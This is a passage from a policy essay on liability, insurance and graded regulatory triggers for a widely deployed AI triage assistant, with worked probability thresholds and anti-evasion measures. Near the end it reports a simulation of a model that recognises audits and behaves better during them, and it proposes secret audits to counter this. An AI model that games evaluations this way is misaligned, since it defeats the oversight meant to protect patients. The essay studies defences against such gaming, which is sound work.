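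The filing also mentions uncapped promises to cover other parties' losses and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that insurance didn't fully pay for, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic can afford such a settlement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the filing that the company has $131 billion on hand, though it has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. A $400 million loss would be about 0.3% of its cash. A company of this size could pay for the triage disaster, so ordinary liability should be enough to make it careful.

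The company that sells the triage product may be much smaller than the developer of the model inside it. If patients can sue only the smaller company, and its contract limits what it can recover from the developer to a year's fees, the smaller company must cover the rest even though the developer has more money. Making the developer liable for flaws in the model's weights would put the obligation on the company better able to pay, without requiring new insurance.

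The insurance industry could also pay $400 million. Trout and colleagues think that private insurers could handle catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with strain, and that policies with limits in the billions are possible by 2030. Current limits are low mainly because insurers don't know how likely a shared failure is or how many of their customers it would affect. Only governments could cover most of a loss in the hundreds of billions, from a pandemic or the collapse of critical infrastructure.

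### Better information or a public guarantee

The other three CSIS proposals are mainly meant to give insurers and regulators better information. One is a national database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Companies would report ordinary incidents voluntarily and in confidence, as pilots report near misses, while a new law would require reports of severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. Another would have state and federal officials jointly review the exclusions and require insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI. Starting in 2019, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, imposed a similar rule for cyber losses.

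These would help with accumulation risk only if the reports named the model and version. An insurer that covers 300 hospitals can't estimate its largest loss without knowing how many of them use the same model.

The last proposal is for governments to license independent organisations that check AI systems against measurable standards. Fathom, the non-profit that developed this idea, sponsored the CSIS paper. Connecticut has authorised a pilot with up to five such organisations from July 2027, in which a successful check would count as evidence in court. A bill in Ohio would go much further. Courts would presume that a developer was not liable for the kinds of harm a licensed organisation had checked for, unless the injured person had clear and convincing evidence of serious wrongdoing, such as concealing a known risk.

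Ohio's approach would be risky for correlated failures. If the checker missed the blood thinner, it would have missed it for all 400 clinics, and the presumption would protect the developer against every patient's claim. Lower insurance premiums would reward the developer for passing the check without leaving patients unpaid.

According to CSIS, the American insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that concerns about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and the two scholars expect a separate market to develop, as one did for cyber losses. CSIS replies that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, that better information would help the AI market develop faster, and that a public backstop would cost nothing if nobody ever needed it. That last point is too optimistic, because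 developers and insurers who expect the government to pay for the worst losses may take more risk long before anyone makes a claim.

The record so far gives the sceptics some support. Trout and colleagues know of no major loss from a weakness common to all AI agents, only demonstrations by researchers, and think frequent updates reduce the danger by removing flaws before they spread. Leung and colleagues note that no accumulated AI loss has yet forced governments and insurers to create a joint scheme. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement concerned how the company obtained and used books, not a failure in its deployed copies.

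An insurer can't tell from a few years without a disaster whether to charge for one every ten years or one every hundred. If a $400 million failure had a 1% chance of happening each year, three years would pass without one 97% of the time. With a 10% chance each year, that would still happen 73% of the time. The lack of such a loss so far is, however, evidence against expecting one every year or two.

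## How should a trigger for a widely deployed model be set?

A regulator, court or insurer could deal with the triage assistant's 12 errors more easily if someone had set a limit on errors in advance. Most existing triggers set no such limit. They either require a report of every serious incident or let the manufacturer choose its own test. Several recent proposals would set a limit, but they differ on who should choose it and what should happen when a model exceeds it.

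### Who should choose the limit?

Levy and Perl propose that the public authority that sets the acceptable failure rate also publish its reasons. People affected by the model could challenge the rate, and the developer would have to test each materially updated version against it. Levy and Perl suggest that courts might come to treat the certified rate as a benchmark, as with accepted levels of risk in aviation and medicines, but they leave the details of liability to later work.

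Those details would decide many cases. Suppose the limit is 3 serious errors per 100,000 consultations. If the assistant makes 4, an injured patient could cite the excess as evidence of a defect. If it makes 2, the developer could cite its compliance in defence, even against patients whose blood thinner the assistant always misreads. Meeting the limit would be as poor a defence against those patients' claims as a good overall record.

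deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, would add an expiry date. A company would file the failure rate it claims for a stated mix of uses, say how long the claim holds, and name the fallback it will switch to if monitoring raises an alarm. If it carried on after an alarm or after the expiry date, it would be breaking a safety rule, which American courts can treat as negligence in itself. That seems a better consequence than automatic liability for exceeding the limit, because a developer can avoid it by acting on the alarm.

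Fodouop (2023), in *The Road to Optimal Safety*, uses individual crashes as the trigger instead of a failure rate. After a driverless car crashed, its manufacturer would give the data to NHTSA, which would recreate the crash in a simulator to find out what could have prevented it, such as braking a second earlier. NHTSA would then decide whether to change its rules for every manufacturer. For example, if one company's car failed to detect a pedestrian in grey clothes against a grey road, NHTSA might require all driverless cars to detect such pedestrians from 100 feet away.

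This would protect pedestrians from cars that hadn't yet made the mistake, including other companies' cars. Fodouop argues that one agency could do it better than fifty state court systems, each of which would need its own simulators and experts. Congress would have to give NHTSA more money and exempt it from part of the usual rulemaking procedure. The main risk is that a rule written to prevent one crash causes others, such as by making cars brake for shadows. Fodouop would have NHTSA estimate each rule's effects on all road users before adopting it, but those estimates would leave out any side effects that the simulator doesn't model.

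Companies that use AI could also set limits for themselves. British financial firms already have to decide how much disruption they can tolerate in each important service. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes that they also decide how wrong a service's answers may become before they switch to a fallback. For example, a credit model used on a new type of customer may keep scoring every application on time while its scores become less accurate, which would never breach a limit on downtime alone.

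*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a similar limit, a "failure budget", which a firm must set before it chooses a model. The firm weights its failures by severity and compares the total per 1,000 requests with the budget. For uses that the EU AI Act treats as high-risk, the paper suggests a limit of 0.1% undetected failures. That would allow the triage assistant 250 undetected failures a month, though its developer predicted 5 serious errors, so a single percentage can't suit every high-risk use.

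A firm's own limit is useful against local problems, such as a faulty drug database, but it detects a general decline poorly because one clinic has too few consultations. Shelby also points out that a firm will struggle to monitor a model it accesses through a provider's interface, because the provider may change the version without notice.

Independent verifiers could check a developer's figures for everyone. Illinois requires outside audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models, and as of July its law was the only American AI law to do so (DLA Piper, 2026). Two members of Congress have drafted a bill to have the federal government license such auditors. California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in September, is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence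 Safety Risks*). The state has until 2028 to decide how it will approve verifiers.

Under the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a company may pay the verifier that assesses it, but not on terms that depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. For correlated failures, the final wording is safer than that version or Ohio's similar bill. But the law sets no failure limit, and verifiers propose their own measures when they apply for approval, so a developer could still choose the most lenient verifier.

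*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) reports that some insurers are experimenting with policies that pay a preset sum when a specified AI failure triggers them. Payment can be quick because nobody has to assess the loss, but the amount may not match the loss, a problem insurers call basis risk. During a drought in Malawi in 2015 and 2016, a regional insurance scheme paid nothing although crops had failed and millions of people were at risk of hunger. The trigger was a computer model's estimate of how many people would need food, and the estimate was far too low, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Indexing the Future*.

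A policy for the triage assistant would have the same weakness if it paid after 12 reported errors in a month, because clinics might report only six. An order to withdraw a version would be a more reliable trigger, because nobody could dispute that it had happened.

### How much evidence should each step require?

Whoever sets the trigger has to weigh two mistakes against each other. Let p be the probability that the model is worse than predicted. C is the cost of acting when the model is fine, and H is the harm of failing to act when it is worse, minus what acting would have cost. The expected cost of acting needlessly is (1 − p) × C, and the expected cost of wrongly doing nothing is p × H. The regulator should act if doing nothing has the higher expected cost, which is the case when

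p > C / (C + H)

If acting needlessly and failing to act when needed would cause equal losses, the threshold is 50%. If failing to act would cause nine times the loss, the threshold is 10%.

If the triage assistant makes serious errors at twice the predicted rate, it makes 5 extra errors a month, which cost $2.5 million at $500,000 each. Suppose a request for the developer's logs costs $20,000 and would lead to a correction one month sooner if the rate has doubled. Then C is $20,000 and H is $2.48 million, so the regulator should ask for the logs if the probability that the rate has doubled is above 0.8%. A recall, which for software could mean returning every clinic to the previous version, might cost $800,000 in work and lost improvements. If the previous version makes errors at the predicted rate, the threshold for a recall is 32%.

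The regulator also needs to turn an error count into a probability that a product is failing more often than predicted. Suppose 5% of such products fail at twice the predicted rate and the rest perform as predicted. Before any errors are counted, the odds that a product is in the worse group are 1 to 19. If the predicted rate is five errors a month, a month with x independent errors multiplies those odds by Wald's likelihood ratio, 2ˣ × e⁻⁵.

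| Serious errors in one month | Probability that the rate has doubled |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1% |
| 8 | 8% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 11 | 42% |
| 12 | 59% |
| 14 | 85% |

Asking for the logs imposes so little burden that it is justified even in a normal month with five errors, so the developer should supply them every month without a trigger. A recall needs 11 errors. That threshold depends on how many products have a doubled error rate, which nobody knows for AI models. If only 1% did, a recall would need 13 errors.

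A presumption of liability should require stronger evidence than a recall does. If a court thought it equally bad to make a blameless developer pay and to leave a deserving patient uncompensated, the probability threshold would be 50%. But a presumption based on the monthly count would apply to every patient injured that month, and even if the error rate had doubled, about half of them would have received bad advice anyway. If the court therefore considered a wrong presumption three times as bad as a missed one, the threshold would be 75%, which corresponds to 14 errors in a month.

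The assistant may injure more people while a regulator waits for better evidence. A court can wait without adding to the injuries, though a patient who can't work may badly need the money. A developer can also reinstall a version it withdrew by mistake, but it may never recover damages it has paid. But a presumption is less drastic if the developer can rebut it by replaying the consultations. A developer that refuses to replay them should face the presumption on weaker evidence, because it is withholding results that could settle the matter.

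Whether to suspend the assistant altogether depends on what would replace it. Suppose the replacement is nurses, who make 3 serious errors per 100,000 consultations and cost $10 more per consultation. If the assistant's rate had doubled to 4 per 100,000, suspending it would prevent 2.5 serious errors a month, worth $1.25 million at $500,000 each, but the nurses would cost an extra $2.5 million. On these figures, suspension isn't worthwhile even if the regulator is certain that the rate has doubled. It becomes worthwhile only if the assistant's rate is above 5 per 100,000, or above 4 if each serious error is valued at $1 million.

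deVadoss found the same effect in a simulation. A system's failure rate rose from 2% to 8%, while the fallback failed 1% of the time. Switching to the fallback after an alarm cut the average number of failures from about 100 to 84. But if using the fallback for one task cost more than about 7% of the harm from one failure, the switch made the total loss larger. A regulator that counted only failures would have seen an improvement whatever the fallback cost.

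### A graded scheme for the triage assistant

The following scheme illustrates these calculations for the triage assistant. Another product would need different numbers. The scheme adds an inquiry, in which doctors read and replay the failed consultations. If an inquiry costs $150,000 and would bring the correction forward by a month, its threshold is 6%, which the assistant reaches at eight errors.

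| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| None; applies every month | The developer reports consultations and serious errors for each version, and supplies the logs |
| 8 serious errors in a month | Doctors read and replay the failed consultations |
| 11 in a month after grouping errors with a shared cause, or equally strong evidence over several months | Every clinic returns to the previous version |
| 1 serious error that recurs in most replays | The developer corrects or works around the flaw everywhere, and clinics contact patients who may be at risk |
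| 1 failure that could soon kill several people | The developer switches off the feature at once and investigates afterwards |
| A probability above 75% that the rate has doubled, or failure to carry out an earlier step | Courts presume that the version is defective, unless the developer proves otherwise |

An assistant that performs as well as predicted would trigger an inquiry in about 13% of months, or once or twice a year. That is frequent, but an inquiry doesn't deprive patients of anything. The same assistant would reach 11 errors in only 1.4% of months. Evidence over several months also counts. For example, three consecutive months with nine errors each imply a 68% probability that the error rate has doubled.

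The inquiry has to come before a recall because the probabilities assume that errors are independent. If errors always came in groups of four, 12 errors would have only three causes, and the probability that the error rate had doubled would be 11% instead of 59%.

Errors with a shared cause need their own rule because the developer may be certain that a flaw exists even when the overall error rate is normal. Suppose 500 of the assistant's patients take the blood thinner each month. Sending all of them to a nurse would cost $5,000, while seven injuries would cost $3.5 million. The developer should therefore send them if there is at least a 1 in 700 chance that the flaw will cause that many injuries in the next month, and a single error that recurs in replays is more than enough evidence of such a chance.

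In the month with 12 errors, the eighth would start an inquiry, and replays would soon reveal the misread drug name. The developer would correct it, and the seven patients on the drug could use the replays to prove a defect. Those seven errors would then count as one, reducing the overall total to six. At that total, the probability that the overall rate has doubled is only 2%, so the clinics could keep the current version.

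Developers might abuse this rule by claiming a shared cause for every group of errors. A cause should qualify only if replays confirm it, and the regulator should count how many new causes appear in a year. If every update brings another misread drug name, the developer probably isn't testing its updates properly.

If a failure could be severe, the model should be restricted before replays are run. Suppose the assistant tells one patient to take ten times the safe dose of a medicine. If the flaw could kill ten people within a month, and the regulator values each life at $10 million, the harm would be $100 million. Switching off advice about doses for two days might cost $200,000, so a 0.2% chance of that harm would justify it. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, suggest automatic restrictions for failures that develop quickly and human decisions for cases that need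 careful thought.

### How could a developer get round it?

A developer could predict a high failure rate so that its model seldom exceeds the prediction. If it predicted 8 errors a month instead of 5, the same calculation would raise the number of errors that triggers a recall from 11 to 14. An assistant that averaged 10 errors a month would then trigger a recall in 14% of months instead of 42%.

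A public limit of the kind Levy and Perl propose would stop the developer from choosing any number it liked. The limit for suspension, 5 per 100,000 in the example, depends only on how well nurses do and what they cost, not on the prediction. But few clinics measure how often their nurses make serious errors. The authority may also have to rely on developers for its evidence, and it could set a limit that the weakest product on the market can meet.

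A developer could also claim a low failure rate by testing on easy cases, for instance by stating that most patients are young when most are old. deVadoss would make the developer pay a penalty that grows with the difference between the stated mix of uses and the real one. In simulations of systems that were actually above the failure limit, developers that could misstate the mix without penalty obtained certification 46% of the time. With a strong penalty, the overall rate of wrongful certification fell to about 0.2%. However, no finite penalty removes every reason to exaggerate, and someone outside the company has to be able to see the real mix.

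A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it. To prevent this, deVadoss suggests that an auditor secretly choose in advance which real cases to check. The auditor would publish an encrypted record of the choice, so that nobody could alter it, and reveal the choice after the audit. deVadoss simulated a system that failed 6% of the time, above the 5% limit, but less than half as often when it recognised a test. If it recognised every test, it passed an ordinary audit 74% of the time and a secret one 0.2%.

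Secret audits work much less well for rare failures. Each simulated audit checked 400 cases. At 2 serious errors per 100,000 consultations, only about one such audit in 125 would find any. For the triage assistant, secret audits can therefore supplement reports from clinics but can't replace them.

The developer might avoid counting how often its model is used. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that records of AI failures rarely include this exposure. A regulator could discourage the omission by estimating use from invoices or cloud records and taking the lowest plausible figure, which would raise the calculated failure rate. Missing failures are harder to deal with, because the developer sees the assistant's advice but not what happened to the patient afterwards. If it never asks the clinics, it can truthfully say that it knows of no injuries.

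The developer wouldn't gain much by splitting the product into many versions if the regulator carried evidence from one version to the next. Splitting could still help if each version had to pass a new test, because a bad version may eventually pass by luck. deVadoss simulated sequences of 24 tests in which about 30% of the versions had a failure rate exactly at the limit and should have failed. When every test allowed the same chance of a mistake, at least one of those versions passed in 23% of the sequences.

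Halving the permitted chance of a mistake at each test reduced that to 1%, but only 21% of the good versions then passed, and almost none did after the fifteenth test. A developer with weekly updates would reach that point in under four months, and patients would then get almost none of its improvements. Another method restored some of the allowance for mistakes each time a version passed. It approved 92% of the good versions, but at least one bad version got through in 34% of sequences. The regulator therefore has to choose between blocking good updates and occasionally approving a bad one. It also has to know which versions belong to the same company, and a developer could hide this by using subsidiaries.

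Secret settlements are harder to prevent. The law can require the developer to report each failure, whether or not anyone sues, and can void any agreement that forbids a patient from speaking to the regulator. But a patient who has received $500,000 has little reason to speak. Suppose reporting a flaw would bring $6 million in claims, and a developer that hides it has a one in five chance of being caught. Hiding the flaw would cost more on average only if the fine exceeded $24 million, on top of the claims. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million.

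Audit records might make discovery more likely. According to DLA Piper, Illinois developers must keep each unredacted audit report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards. But the report won't include a flaw that the auditor never learned about. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a company that acts on a danger may lose money and reputation while a less careful competitor gains customers. They recommend industry-wide standards, but these don't remove the advantage of hiding a failure that nobody else knows about.

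### What if clinics don't report?

Clinics may also not report errors, because a report takes time and could expose a nurse's mistake. If clinics reported only half of all serious errors, an assistant with twice the predicted error rate would appear to match the prediction.

The law could protect clinics that report promptly by preventing patients from using the report itself as evidence against them. The regulator could also look for missed errors in hospital records. Reading random consultations would be impractical at 2 errors per 100,000, but searching for patients who were told to wait by the assistant and then admitted to a hospital within a week would produce a much shorter list. Doctors would still have to decide which admissions the assistant should have foreseen. The search would also miss patients who died at home, and many countries make it hard for regulators to link clinic and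 hospital records.

Better reporting raises the count of reported errors even if the assistant hasn't changed. The regulator would need a few months of hospital data to find out what share of errors the clinics had been reporting, and until then it shouldn't order a recall on the count alone.

### What if suspension does more harm?

Suspending a model everywhere can injure people who would have received good advice from it. O'Brien and colleagues, who write mainly about catastrophic risks, acknowledge that a shutdown could cause deaths in some industries. They list milder steps, such as blocking certain users, limiting how often people can use the model, switching off features and banning high-stakes uses. In one of their examples, a company restricts its model for most customers but exempts emergency services it has approved in advance.

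For the triage assistant, the equivalent would be to send patients who have chest pain or take the blood thinner to nurses first, and leave people with colds to the assistant. This depends on knowing which patients are at risk. If the errors are scattered across all complaints, the milder steps may not prevent many of them.

The clinics also need enough nurses. At ten minutes per consultation, fully replacing the assistant would take about 42,000 hours a month, or roughly 300 full-time nurses. Shelby argues that a fallback doesn't count as protection unless the firm staffs it and practises using it. A regulator could require clinics to run without the assistant for one day every few months and report how long patients waited. But a clinic that kept enough nurses to replace the assistant at any moment would lose most of the savings it bought the assistant for.

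Insurance with a preset payment could cover part of the cost. If a regulator suspended the assistant, each clinic could automatically receive $10 per consultation, or $6,250 a month on average, to pay for extra nurses. All 400 clinics would claim at once, but the insurer would know in advance that the total couldn't exceed $2.5 million a month. Clinics would also have less reason to hide errors for fear of losing the assistant. But the money wouldn't make 300 more trained nurses immediately available, and other users of the same model might be trying to hire them too.

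Returning to the previous version avoids the staffing problem, so the scheme relies on it for an ordinary rise in errors. Rolling back fails if the old version has the same flaw, or a worse one that the update fixed. The developer should replay the recent failures on the old version before reinstalling it.
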